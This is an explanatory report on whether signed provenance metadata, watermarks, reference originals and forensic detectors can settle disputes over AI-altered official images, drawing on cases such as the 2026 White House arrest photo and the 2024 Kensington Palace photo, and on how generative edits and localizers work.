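# Can provenance metadata and forensic detection settle disputes over AI-altered official images?

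## What is in dispute when an official image is challenged

Governments, police forces, armies and royal households publish photographs of arrests, treaty signings, family occasions and military operations. Newspapers reprint them, archives keep them, and people who were not there rely on them as evidence of what happened. Generative AI, software that produces images from written instructions, has made these photographs very easy to alter. Anyone can upload one, ask for a different expression on one face, and within seconds get a version in which nothing else seems to have changed. People now accuse public bodies of publishing altered photographs, sometimes rightly and sometimes not, and both sides need a way to find out whether the accusation is true.

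An official image is a photograph or video frame that a public body or office-holder publishes as a record of something that happened. This definition is narrower than the one in the US Department of Defense instruction *Visual Information (VI)* (2011), which covers every photograph and video that people acting for the department produce and so would include a recruiting poster. Nobody relies on a recruiting poster to learn what took place, and the same instruction lets staff add special effects to recruiting and training material only where viewers can readily see that the result does not portray an actual event. The issuer of a disputed picture is the body or account that publishes it, whether or not anyone there made the edit.

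Worry about altered official images is older than generative AI. In 1995 the Department of Defense responded to digital editing by prohibiting the alteration of its official photographs. It exempted ordinary darkroom techniques such as adjusting contrast, balancing colour, and "dodging" and "burning" (lightening or darkening parts of a print). The 2011 instruction keeps the prohibition but allows staff to crop a picture, or to mask parts of it for investigative or privacy reasons, if the caption mentions the change. In July 2025 the department added that its public affairs staff may use AI only in ways that uphold the department's credibility (Department of Defense, 2025).

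Rules like these need to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. A localized edit changes the meaning of one part of a photograph, such as a face, while the rest looks the same. A material alteration changes what a viewer would conclude about the event. An edit is often both, but swapping the make of a car parked at the edge of an arrest scene is a localized edit that probably changes nobody's conclusions. Darkening a whole photograph until an afternoon looks like night could be a material alteration without being a localized edit.

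The European Commission (2026) drew a similar line in its July 2026 guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. The rules, which took effect on August 2 according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), require the makers of AI tools to mark what their tools produce, except for minor edits. The Commission's examples of minor edits include slight cropping, colour correction, removing red-eye and blurring faces. Its examples of changes that need a mark include substantial facial modification, altering a person's skin colour, and removing people where that changes the meaning.

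The Commission wrote that list for every kind of image, and it fits official images imperfectly. For example, it counts deleting a background as a minor edit. That is fine for a product photograph, but the background of a police photograph of a protest may show the officer whose conduct is at issue. The Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment, which official images require because whether a change is material depends on what the picture is supposed to record.

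### Four questions

Suppose a police force posts an arrest photograph that shows two officers leading a weeping man down the steps of a house. His lawyer says that he never wept, and the force replies that the photograph is authentic. (The example is invented, though the White House faced a dispute over an arrest photograph in 2026.) In this example, an officer took the picture, and a press officer then cropped it, brightened it, and used an AI editor to turn the man's calm face into a weeping one. The dispute raises four questions, which have different answers.

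- Who issued the picture? The police force did, and nobody denies it.
- Did it change after capture? Yes, in three ways: the crop, the brightening and the face.
- Does the change matter? The crop and the brightening do not. The face does, because viewers will conclude that the man broke down.
- Does the picture truthfully represent the event? Only in part. Officers did arrest this man on these steps, but he did not weep.

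Changing one detail of the story can change one answer without changing the others. If a prankster posted the edited picture from an imitation account, the force did not issue it, but the other answers stay the same. If the man wept ten minutes later in the police car, the altered face shows something that happened but that the camera did not record. If nobody edited the picture, but the officers walked him down the steps a second time for the photographer, the picture is unaltered but still misleading.

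Knowing that a picture changed after capture is also less informative than it sounds. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that some photo applications apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it. A finding that an image was altered, with no further detail, would therefore apply to many honest photographs.

Courts face the same confusion. According to Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?*, a court that asks whether a video is authentic may mean whether it is the file that someone submitted, whether it accurately depicts what it is said to show, whether it is an original or a copy, or whether anyone tampered with it. The article recommends addressing these questions one at a time. It also describes a case in which one lawyer received a file by AirDrop and texted it to the other side. The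 two sides worked from different copies and did not notice until deliberations.

Specialists also disagree about what "authentic" means. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a technical standard, also called C2PA, for recording where a file came from. It defines authenticity as a set of facts about digital content that software can verify as free of tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) uses the word to mean that the content truthfully represents real events. If the police force changed the face in its photograph and then signed the file, the photograph would be authentic by C2PA's definition but not by the paper's.

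### Provenance and truth

Golaszewski and colleagues reserve the word "provenance" for a file's history, meaning what made it, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Separating provenance from truth removes much of the confusion, and the people who build provenance tools insist on the distinction. C2PA acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that how much people should trust the content depends on how much they trust whoever signed it.

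An image with a perfect file history can still mislead in at least two ways. First, someone can present a legitimate picture out of context. A real photograph of last year's riot, captioned with this year's date, passes every test on the pixels. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that technical checks can create a false sense of trust in such cases. Second, someone can stage the scene by rearranging it before the picture is taken. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, notes in *Best Practices for Image Authentication* that detecting staging may require other pictures of the scene or help from investigators who attended it.

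A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. SWGDE notes that matching hashes can show that a copy is identical to the file it came from, but they are not evidence that the scene in the picture was true.

### Four kinds of evidence

Forensic detection works from the disputed file alone, so a critic does not need the issuer's cooperation. An examiner or a program looks for traces of editing, such as a break in the compression pattern, noise that does not match the surrounding area, or light falling from the wrong side. Programs called whole-image detectors give a single score for how likely the image is to contain AI-generated content, while localizers label individual pixels as altered. SWGDE warns that a skilled editor can change a single still image in ways that a trained examiner may miss, and recommends examining a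 series of pictures, or video, instead.

Signed provenance metadata relies on what the issuer or its equipment recorded. Metadata is information stored in an image file, such as the time and the camera model. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, but signed metadata carries a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If somebody alters the signed information, the signature no longer matches. C2PA's version is publicly called a Content Credential. It is held in a block of signed data called a manifest, which may list the device that took the picture and the edits that followed.

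Watermarks and fingerprints help when that metadata is missing. A watermark is an invisible signal in the pixels that a matching decoder can read. A fingerprint is a compact summary of how an image looks, stored in a database so that copies can be matched to it later. Either can lead back to a stored manifest after the file has lost its own. An AI company can also watermark everything its tools produce, to show that the tool was used on an image. Because two different images can share a fingerprint, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review any match, and that only forensic investigators, not the public, see these matches.

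The remaining kind of evidence is a reference original, an earlier or independent picture of the same moment, such as the untouched camera file, the next frame in the sequence, or a bystander's video. Comparing the official image with it takes little technology and ordinary people can follow the comparison, but a suitable picture has to exist and someone has to make it available.

| Evidence | Who issued it? | Did it change after capture? | Does the change matter? | Is it truthful? |
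|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection | No | Yes, with errors | Helps, by marking where | Rarely; it may turn up clues to staging |
| Signed provenance metadata | Yes, if the checker trusts the signer | Yes since signing; before that, only what the signer recorded | Helps, if the record includes the place and type of edit | No |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Sometimes, through a stored record | Sometimes, if it reveals an AI tool or leads to an earlier version | Only through the record it leads to | No |
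| Reference original | No | Yes | Yes, once people see both versions | Partly, if an independent person took it |

A person has to judge whether a change matters. A localizer can mark the man's face, and a manifest can record that an AI editor changed that region, but neither can determine whether weeping alters the story. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show where an edit occurred, with a small copy of the earlier version where possible, so that viewers can make that judgement themselves.

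The truth of an image is even harder to establish. An independent reference original comes closest to doing so, because someone else recorded the same event with a second camera. But if the officers staged the walk down the steps, both recordings show a staged event.

### Two opposite errors

Any of these methods can lead people to accept an altered image or reject a genuine one. A detector gives each image a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which an image counts as altered. Raising the cut-off lets more altered images through but flags fewer genuine ones. Young and colleagues observe that people trust a detector more the better it performs, so the altered images it misses do the most damage.

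The two possible errors harm different people. If the public accepts the arrest photograph edited to show the man weeping, he suffers. If he did weep and the public rejects a genuine photograph, the police lose an honest record. But a habit of rejecting genuine images would also help the police when a bystander films them beating someone.

Some people will deliberately cause genuine images to be judged fake. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who feeds a genuine photograph into an AI generator to make a near-identical copy. A detector correctly flags the copy, and the attacker then cites that result as evidence that the original is fake.

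Missing credentials can do similar harm without any attacker. C2PA's own guide begins its answer on whether to distrust media without Content Credentials with "Maybe," then explains that adding them is optional and that their absence alone justifies no conclusion. Young and colleagues nonetheless think people may grow more sceptical of pictures without credentials as credentials become common. That would disadvantage witnesses whose phones are too old to add them.

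### What it means to settle a dispute

Settling a dispute over an official image means reaching a finding that a party who distrusts the issuer can check and has no good reason to reject. An assurance from the issuer's press office does not meet this standard, even when it is true, and neither does a score from a detector that only one side can run. Universal agreement is not necessary, since some people will reject any finding.

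*Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares provenance services to a notary, an outsider who witnesses a document and keeps a register that others can consult. The comparison works only if both the person presenting the document and the person checking it trust the notary. The agencies therefore warn organizations about the perception of "self-signing", where a body vouches for its own record, and suggest bringing in outside operators or auditors. For most companies this is a matter of reputation, but it may be the central problem for a police force whose honesty is in dispute.

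SWGDE says an examiner cannot prove that an image was not manipulated, and that even a thorough examination can establish only that manipulation is unlikely. It requires a second, comparably trained person to review the result independently. A critic who has repeated the method and found nothing wrong may still have doubts, but no longer has a good reason to reject the finding.

In the arrest example, the force's signature on the published photograph would show the lawyer that it came from the force, which he never doubted. The original camera file would help more, but if the force produces it from its own server a week into the argument, he can reasonably wonder whether it has been altered. A neighbour's phone video of the same few seconds would leave much less to argue about, provided the neighbour has no stake in the case and both sides can examine the file. It could establish that somebody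 changed the face in the photograph and that the man was calm on the steps, but not what he did after the car door closed.

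## How recent disputes over official images were resolved

On January 22, 2026, the White House published a picture much like the invented arrest photograph. The dispute over it is the best documented of the recent cases.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, on the Thursday after she helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. A local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently serves as a pastor there. That morning Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph on X of Levy Armstrong under arrest with a neutral expression. About thirty minutes later the official White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was now distressed and crying. The caption called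 her "a far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted the crying version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

Many X users replied that the picture had been manipulated. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) reports that the post soon carried a Community Note, a correction written by X users and shown under a post, that described the image as "digitally altered". Jordan Kushner, one of Levy Armstrong's lawyers, told CBS News that the picture was a huge insult to her and would prejudice potential jurors.

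Noem's post did the most to settle the dispute over Levy Armstrong's arrest photo, because anyone could compare her version with the White House's. The comparison shows that the pictures differ but not which one was altered, though other evidence left little doubt. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* traced both versions with image search tools and found that the calm one first appeared in Noem's posts, while the weeping one seems to have appeared first on the White House account. Kushner, who was present at the arrest, told the outlet that Levy Armstrong "definitely wasn't crying". Noem's department was publicising the arrest, and she had no obvious motive to make Levy Armstrong look composed, so even readers who distrust the whole administration have little reason to distrust her version.

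Without Noem's post, the edit might have gone unnoticed. The image was highly realistic and had no visible mark, and the change was apparent only by comparison with the other version, as reporters noted in NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that somebody had probably used AI, though it was not clear how they made the edit. PetaPixel reported the Guardian's observation that Levy Armstrong's skin also looked darker in the White House version. The new expression and darker skin both resemble the European Commission's examples of edits that need a mark, though its rules were not yet in force.

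SynthID, the watermark that Google's AI tools place in images they make or edit, gave the least reliable evidence in the case. The Intercept ran the White House picture through Google's SynthID checker, which indicated that the picture had been altered with Google's AI, and published that finding. Google then asked for further tests, which produced inconsistent results, and in one of them the checker classed the weeping picture as authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy" but did not answer repeated questions about it. Two days after publication, The Intercept rewrote the article and its headline.

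A checker that reads one company's watermark can at best show that the company's tool was used on a file. If it finds no watermark, the file may still have been edited in other software, or the watermark may be too damaged to read, so the checker could never establish that an image was authentic. If Noem had posted nothing, Levy Armstrong's side would have had to rely on a witness with an obvious interest in the case and a Google result that reversed within days, and the White House could have quoted the second result. Because Noem did post, the reversal changed only what people could say about the software and had no bearing on whether the tears were real.

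When CBS News asked the White House whether the photograph had been altered, the press office sent a link to a post in which its spokesman Kaelan Dorr had written, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." NOTUS treated this as an admission, and it comes close to one, since calling an arrest photograph a meme implies that it was altered. It is also a defence, because memes are not presented as factual records. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame partly supported that defence in comments to the news agency AFP, published in Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*. He said such pictures could be seen as the modern version of newspaper political cartoons, but that they showed a "notable lack of decorum" when they came through official channels.

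The comparison with cartoons is weak for this picture. The White House had often posted AI images, but Fortune (2026) described those as cartoonlike and said this one raised new alarm because it was realistic. It had no label and was posted half an hour after a genuine photograph of the same moment. A viewer who saw only the second post would have taken it for a record of the arrest. The White House told NOTUS in an email that its account "often posts memes" but that photographs of detainees that the president had shown reporters that week "were not digitally altered". Nobody outside the press office can tell from the pictures which category one belongs to, and Farid complained that posts like this one make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares.

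The White House seems to have faced few consequences for the altered picture. Atlanta Black Star (2026) reported at the end of January that no correction had followed. Defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that the picture could prejudice the case, since some people would read weakness and fear as guilt, and that he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, also a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that he would work to prevent a repeat but expected no dismissal and no meaningful sanction from a judge. NOTUS pointed out that no federal law covers altered images of people in general. The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies to intimate images.

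### Trump's photograph with Xi Jinping

President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on September 23, 2026, and a B-1 bomber flew over the ceremony. The next morning Trump posted a picture on his platform, Truth Social, that showed him standing straight and saluting beside Xi as the bomber passed. The words "Only Trump" ran across the top.

Objections started within hours, mostly from journalists and ordinary users on X and Bluesky. Some had already found a Reuters photograph that appeared to be the source, according to *'Where's Melania?' Trump pic raises eyebrows* (2026), which the left-leaning site Raw Story published at 10:15 that morning. The woman behind Trump in the Reuters photograph was Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol. In Trump's version she had a different face, which many people thought belonged to Natalie Harp, one of his closest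 aides.

Press photographers had covered the ceremony, so there were many originals to compare with the posted picture. The Danish newspaper B.T. printed the Truth Social picture beside a photograph by AFP's Brendan Smialowski. *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026) lists the differences. In the originals, Trump grimaces as the bomber passes. He wore gloves at the ceremony, but one seems to be missing from the posted picture. The aircraft, Xi's appearance, parts of the background and the woman's clothes also differ. Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Sharing Photo With MAGA Official's Face Seemingly Edited* (2026) mentions that Crowley also posted several photographs of her own from the event.

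Small differences all over a picture suggest that an AI model redrew every pixel when asked to change only one part. That would explain the missing glove, which nobody had any reason to remove. It would also make the user's intent hard to determine, because they might have asked only for a salute and a calmer face and got a new woman in the background as a by-product.

Other claims about the picture were less certain. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* opened by reporting that somebody had digitally erased several attendees, citing footage that shows both first ladies, who are missing from Trump's version. It later acknowledged that they might be "either cropped out or obscured". One Bluesky user thought that Trump had three arms, a common sign of a poorly made AI image. According to Raw Story, another replied that the extra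 arm belonged to Melania Trump, who was standing behind him, and that other pictures of the scene showed both wives. If the second user was right, which only those other pictures could confirm, the apparent glitch was accurate and the first lady was at least partly hidden from the camera rather than deleted.

Forensic opinion came later and added less. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) summarises a PetaPixel report in which experts pointed to inconsistent lighting, skin tones and edges around the substituted figure. The summary does not name the experts or establish whether the editor used generative AI or older compositing software. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) also cites experts who assume that AI was used. On September 28, the Spanish public broadcaster's fact-checkers reached a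 firmer verdict in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), which classed the picture as manipulated with AI.

The Jerusalem Post reported that neither Trump nor the White House had commented by September 25, and Madsen wrote that nobody knew who had made the changes. The photographs therefore showed, without any help from the issuer, that the image had been altered, but they did not show whose face replaced Crowley's. A press photograph of Crowley can establish only that the face is no longer hers, and a resemblance to Harp is a matter of opinion.

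### The column and the golden eagle

Two smaller disputes went differently, because marks left by software carried more of the weight.

In October 2026 Trump posted a set of photographs on Truth Social to show off restoration work at the White House. One paired a picture of an old column with a picture of the same column restored. Reddit users counted the steps and found that the number differed between the two sides of the restored column, and that neither side matched the "before" picture. The two pictures were also suspiciously alike in camera angle and fine detail. Google's detection tool then labelled the restored half as "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

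The finding relied largely on the tool's label, and the account includes no admission from the White House. The summary adds that the label does not prove which software somebody used or how much they changed. That caution is reasonable after the SynthID episode in January, but here the label was consistent with errors that anyone could see. The "before" picture also served as a weak reference. It cannot show what the column looked like after the work, but a restoration would not normally leave different numbers of steps on the column's two sides.

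In the earlier case, the White House posted a picture on X on June 29, 2026, that showed a golden eagle attached to the Truman Balcony, with the caption "A Golden Gift to the White House for its 250th Birthday Year!" Trump also posted it. Henderson (2026) reported in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* that the image's metadata showed it was AI-generated. Such metadata is good evidence about the picture, since few people would add a false record that AI had made their own image. But it doesn't indicate whether the gift was real, because someone could have made the picture to show a real eagle that workmen were about to install.

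In both cases the subject was a fixture on a famous building, so a photographer could have checked it the next day if anyone had disputed the image. Nobody can go back and check a woman's expression during her arrest, so for that kind of picture the reference original has to exist already.

### Kensington Palace and the Westbrook police

Admissions ended two earlier disputes. Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, and her three children on March 10, 2024, amid rumours about her health after abdominal surgery in January. Viewers noticed flaws, especially around Princess Charlotte's left hand and sleeve. That evening the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse, Reuters and Getty Images told their clients to stop using the picture. The file's metadata showed that it had been saved in Adobe Photoshop, but not what had been changed. The next day the princess apologised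 on the palace's account and wrote that, like many amateur photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing.

Her statement settled whether somebody had altered the photograph, but the palace declined to publish the unedited version, which left people still wanting to know what the family had looked like in front of the camera. Outsiders could check only the visible signs of editing, and the rumours continued. The agencies had acted before the admission and without an original, relying on their own editors' inspection of the picture. This is a partial exception to the idea that only an original or an admission can settle a dispute, though deciding whether to keep distributing a picture takes less proof than establishing what happened.

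The police in Westbrook, Maine, went further to correct a similar mistake in the summer of 2025. The department posted a photograph of seized drugs on Facebook. Commenters pointed to garbled lettering on the packaging and accused the department of using AI. The department denied this at first, then retracted the denial and apologised. An officer had used an app to add the department's patch to the photograph, and the app had redrawn the packaging and other details without anyone at the department noticing. The police published the original and invited local television reporters to see the evidence.

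The denial was probably sincere. The people who made it knew that the drugs were real and that they had asked only for a badge, so they were confident in the image even though none of them had compared it with the original photograph. An issuer's assurance can therefore be honest but wrong. The remedy was unusually good because sceptics could inspect first the untouched photograph and then the drugs themselves.

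### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, a video spread online that showed someone throwing bags out of an upper window of the White House. Trump had been out of public view for several days, and rumours on social media falsely claimed he was dead. On September 2, the Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy showed him the video in the Oval Office. "That's probably AI-generated," Trump answered. According to Fortune (2025), he said that the windows were armoured and bulletproof, weighed about 600 pounds each and did not open, and that his wife had been complaining about the lack of fresh air.

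In this case, Trump disputed a video that came from an outsider. If the White House windows could not open, as he claimed, the footage had to be fake, whatever the pixels looked like. But his own press office had already told reporters that the video was real and showed a contractor doing routine maintenance while he was away. That confirmation was much stronger evidence against his claim than a detector score could have been, because the White House would have benefited from a finding that the video was fake. In the same session where he disputed the video, Trump said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

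The case was easy to resolve because a second office in the same building contradicted the first. If the staff had repeated the president's claim, whoever filmed the window would have had to produce the original file, find a second witness, or hope that another camera had recorded the same thing. Protesters who film the police in a country without a free press are usually in that position, and no government press officer will inadvertently confirm their footage.

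### How far originals and admissions explain the outcomes

Reference originals or admissions appear in most of these cases, which is consistent with the hypothesis that they usually settle such disputes. Comparison with other photographs settled the pictures of Levy Armstrong and Xi. Statements by the issuer or its staff settled the family photograph, the drug seizure and the window video, and in Westbrook the police also supplied an original. The column and the eagle count against the hypothesis, because software labels and metadata helped more there than any original. Expert opinion supported several findings, but no whole-image detector decided any of them by itself.

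The cases are a biased sample, however, because disputes become news when somebody can demonstrate the alteration, which is easiest with another version of the image. If a police photograph existed in only one copy and its editor had checked for errors such as garbled lettering or extra fingers, critics would have a suspicion but no evidence to publish. The seven cases don't show how common such edits are, and they reveal even less about how well forensic tools would work without another version for comparison. Most also involve one White House, which had so little interest in concealment that it used the altered arrest photograph half an hour after a cabinet member had published the real one.

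| Case | What raised doubts | What settled it | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Armstrong arrest, January 2026 | Noem's earlier post of the same scene | That post, backed by a witness and the "memes" reply | Which software made the edit |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A changed face, a missing glove | Press photographs and footage of the ceremony | Who edited it, and whose face it shows |
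| White House column, October 2026 | Mismatched steps | Google's label naming OpenAI, together with the steps | What the restored column looks like |
| Golden eagle, June 2026 | Metadata | Metadata | Whether a real eagle was planned |
| Kensington Palace, March 2024 | Flaws around a child's hand and sleeve | The princess's admission | What the unedited photograph showed |
| Westbrook police, summer 2025 | Garbled lettering | Admission, original photograph and inspection of the drugs | Little |
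| White House window, September 2025 | Trump's claim that the windows do not open | Confirmation by his own press office | Little |

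## What a generative edit changes in an image and how forensic tools look for it

When a picture exists in only one version, an examiner has just the published file to work with. Every camera leaves faint traces in the files it saves, and editing disturbs them, so it helps to know how a camera makes them. The invented arrest photograph can serve as the example again, as it was before anyone at the police force touched it.

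### From the sensor to the file

Each pixel on a camera's sensor sits behind a filter that lets through only red, green or blue light, so it records one colour. The camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a process called colour interpolation. Because the camera applies the same rule everywhere, interpolation leaves a regular pattern across the whole picture. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) lists this pattern among several traces that are barely visible but that software can measure.

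Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor make each pixel read slightly too bright or too dark, by a proportion that stays the same from one picture to the next. Examiners call this photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. To measure it, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, used 20 pictures from each phone and kept only what a noise-removal program took out of them. Combining the removed noise from all 20 cancels out the scenes and leaves the sensor's pattern. They compared that pattern with the noise in a new picture. If the phone took the picture, the two should match far better when they line up exactly than when one is shifted.

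Phones have made this test less reliable because their software processes each picture heavily before saving it. Loison and colleagues tried it on 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. The scores for the right phone overlapped with those for other phones of the same model, so the usual cut-off could not separate them. Part of the pattern was common to every phone of a model. Subtracting the average score of the other phones improved the results, but an examiner then needs pictures from several phones with the same software version. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces false matches on several Galaxy models to diagonal patterns that the phones share.

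Finally, the camera saves the picture as a JPEG. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The rounding makes the file small and leaves a faint grid of block edges.

Saving the picture a second time leaves a different mark. Kwon and colleagues give an example where the step for one wave is 7 at the first save and 2 at the second. After the first save, the wave's strength can only be a multiple of 7. The second save divides that strength by 2 and rounds it, which gives 0, 4, 7, 11, 14 and so on, with gaps at values such as 1, 2, 5 and 6. A part of the picture that went through only the second save does not have these gaps.

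### Spliced edits

Suppose the press officer opens the photograph in an editor, draws an outline, called a mask, around the man's face and types "weeping". A generative model fills the masked area with a new face that suits the prompt and the surrounding picture. The software then pastes that area back into the original, producing what is called a spliced edit. Adobe's Photoshop works this way and softens the border by a few pixels, according to *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 272,000 AI-edited images made for testing forensic tools.

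The officers, the steps and the house keep their original pixels, including the sensor noise and interpolation pattern. When the press officer saves the file, those areas go through JPEG compression for the second time and the new face goes through it for the first. Even if the face had come from another JPEG, its old 8-by-8 grid would probably not line up with the photograph's, because only one of the 64 possible alignments is a match.

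### Fully regenerated edits

The pasting step is optional. The models in *TGIF2* generate a complete new picture even when the user masks only a face, and if the software saves that picture unchanged, the result is a fully regenerated edit.

The changes outside the mask come mainly from the way these models store images. Most are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To save computing time, they do this on a compressed version of the image. An encoder shrinks the photograph to a small grid of numbers that describes what it shows, the model redraws the relevant part of the grid, and a decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels. The grid is too small to hold the random sensor noise, so the decoder produces clean new pixels for the steps and the house as well as the face.

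In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, without asking for any edit. That alone reproduced 97% of the change that a normal edit makes to the fine detail of the background. In one of their examples, the mask covers only a person's nose, but the area around the eye is visibly distorted.

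Repeatedly passing an image through the encoder and decoder makes the damage worse. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) reports that tens of these round trips corrupt an image even when nobody edits it, and that a model told to leave a picture unchanged will still gradually alter it. A few newer generators work directly on pixels, without an encoder, so not every AI image carries this trace.

### Why "make her cry" usually redraws everything

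Many people now edit pictures by typing an instruction, without drawing a mask. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes one such editor and shows why this method tends to regenerate the whole picture. The software converts the photograph and the instruction into tokens, small units of data, and joins them into one sequence. The model generates new image tokens from that sequence, and the decoder turns them into a picture. The original photograph guides the result, but the software copies none of its pixels. *MaskFlow* (2026) notes that instruction editors in general usually predict the entire image and have nothing that confines them to one region.

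Commercial editors are harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's technical reference, programmers can choose how closely some of its models match the features of an input image, especially faces. That setting would have little purpose if the software kept the original pixels. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a user quotes OpenAI's guide, which describes masking with its GPT Image model as "entirely prompt-based". The user adds that the model redraws the whole image, matching the unmasked part to the original as closely as it can.

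Generative edits can cause large unwanted changes outside the area to be edited. *ConserveEdit* (2026) ran 1,053 test edits through Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available editor, and measured how much the rest of the image changed. The result was 12.1 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly a quarter of the full brightness range. Small shifts in position probably explain much of that error, because moving an edge by a few pixels changes every pixel along it.

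However, anyone can turn a fully regenerated edit into a spliced one. When *ConserveEdit* used a mask to paste only the edited region back into the source image, everything else stayed bit-for-bit identical to the source. An examiner who knows which editor someone used therefore still doesn't know whether the edit is fully regenerated or spliced.

### Programs that mark the altered area

Localizers usually show their results as a coloured map of the picture. CAT-Net, a localizer built by Kwon and colleagues, reads both the pixels and the rounded frequency values stored in the JPEG file. One part of the program looks for visual irregularities, and another looks for areas where the frequency values lack the gaps that a second save leaves. It assumes that the untouched area was compressed twice on the same grid and that the altered area was not. *PhotoHolmes* (2024), a collection of forensic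 programs, includes a simpler method, ZERO, which finds the main JPEG grid and marks places where the grid is shifted or absent.

TruFor relies on noise and, unlike a PRNU test, needs no other pictures from the same camera. To build it, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) first trained a program on 24,757 genuine photographs from 1,475 camera models. The program learned to produce the same noise pattern for two small patches if they came from the same camera model and the same position in the frame and had the same history of resizing, compression and other processing, and different patterns otherwise. A genuine photograph should then show one regular pattern throughout, which a pasted face would interrupt.

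A second program, trained on genuine and altered images, combines the noise pattern with the visible picture and draws the map. Genuine areas sometimes have odd noise too, so TruFor produces a confidence map that shows where the first map is likely to be wrong. It uses both maps to calculate a single score for the whole image.

Reconstruction-error methods use a model to rebuild the picture and measure the error. Whether a high or low error is suspicious depends on the model. *AEROBLADE* (2024) uses the encoder and decoder of an image generator. A picture made by such a generator passes through them again with little loss, whereas a real photograph loses more, so a low error is suspicious. The method works best with the encoder and decoder of the generator that made the image, but it also detected images from Midjourney, whose components are not public.

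Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification*, use a model trained to fill in missing patches of real photographs. They assume that it will rebuild real areas well and generated areas badly, so they treat high error as suspicious. The program first makes a rough map of the suspicious areas. It then uses that map to increase the model's errors in those areas, and draws a cleaner map from the second set of errors.

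### Programs that score the whole image

The strongest recent whole-image detectors use a large vision model, a general-purpose program trained on enormous numbers of pictures. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) describes the method. The picture is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the vision model turns it into a list of numbers, and a very simple classifier converts the list into a score. After training on 162,000 images from one version of Stable Diffusion and as many real photographs, the detector also recognised images from nine other generators. The method assumes that generated images have something in common, whichever model made them.

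To find out what the detector reacts to, researchers took 1,000 real photographs, partly turned each one into noise and had a diffusion model rebuild it. The more noise they added, the more the model redrew. The detector's score rose sharply while the copies still looked almost identical to the originals, so it was not reacting to visible mistakes.

The researchers then made hybrid images that combined the broad variations in brightness and colour from one picture with the fine detail from the other. The detector's score depended mostly on the broad variations. This probably explains why such detectors still work well after resizing and compression, which mainly destroy fine detail.

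Most detectors still average the whole image into a single score, which doesn't show where an edit was made. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) describes a new method that gets a rough map of the edits from the same kind of vision model by disturbing the image slightly and measuring how much the numbers for each patch change.

### What full regeneration hides and what it reveals

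A localizer finds an altered face by comparing it with the rest of the picture. This works on a spliced edit because the rest of the picture carries the camera's traces and the face does not. In a fully regenerated edit, the same decoder has produced both, so the contrast is gone. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) observe in *TGIF*, an earlier version of the *TGIF2* collection, that regeneration removes most of the invisible traces, including compression artifacts and camera noise. CAT-Net and TruFor found most spliced areas in *TGIF2* but almost nothing reliable in the fully regenerated versions.

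| Tool | Input | Output | Effect of full regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
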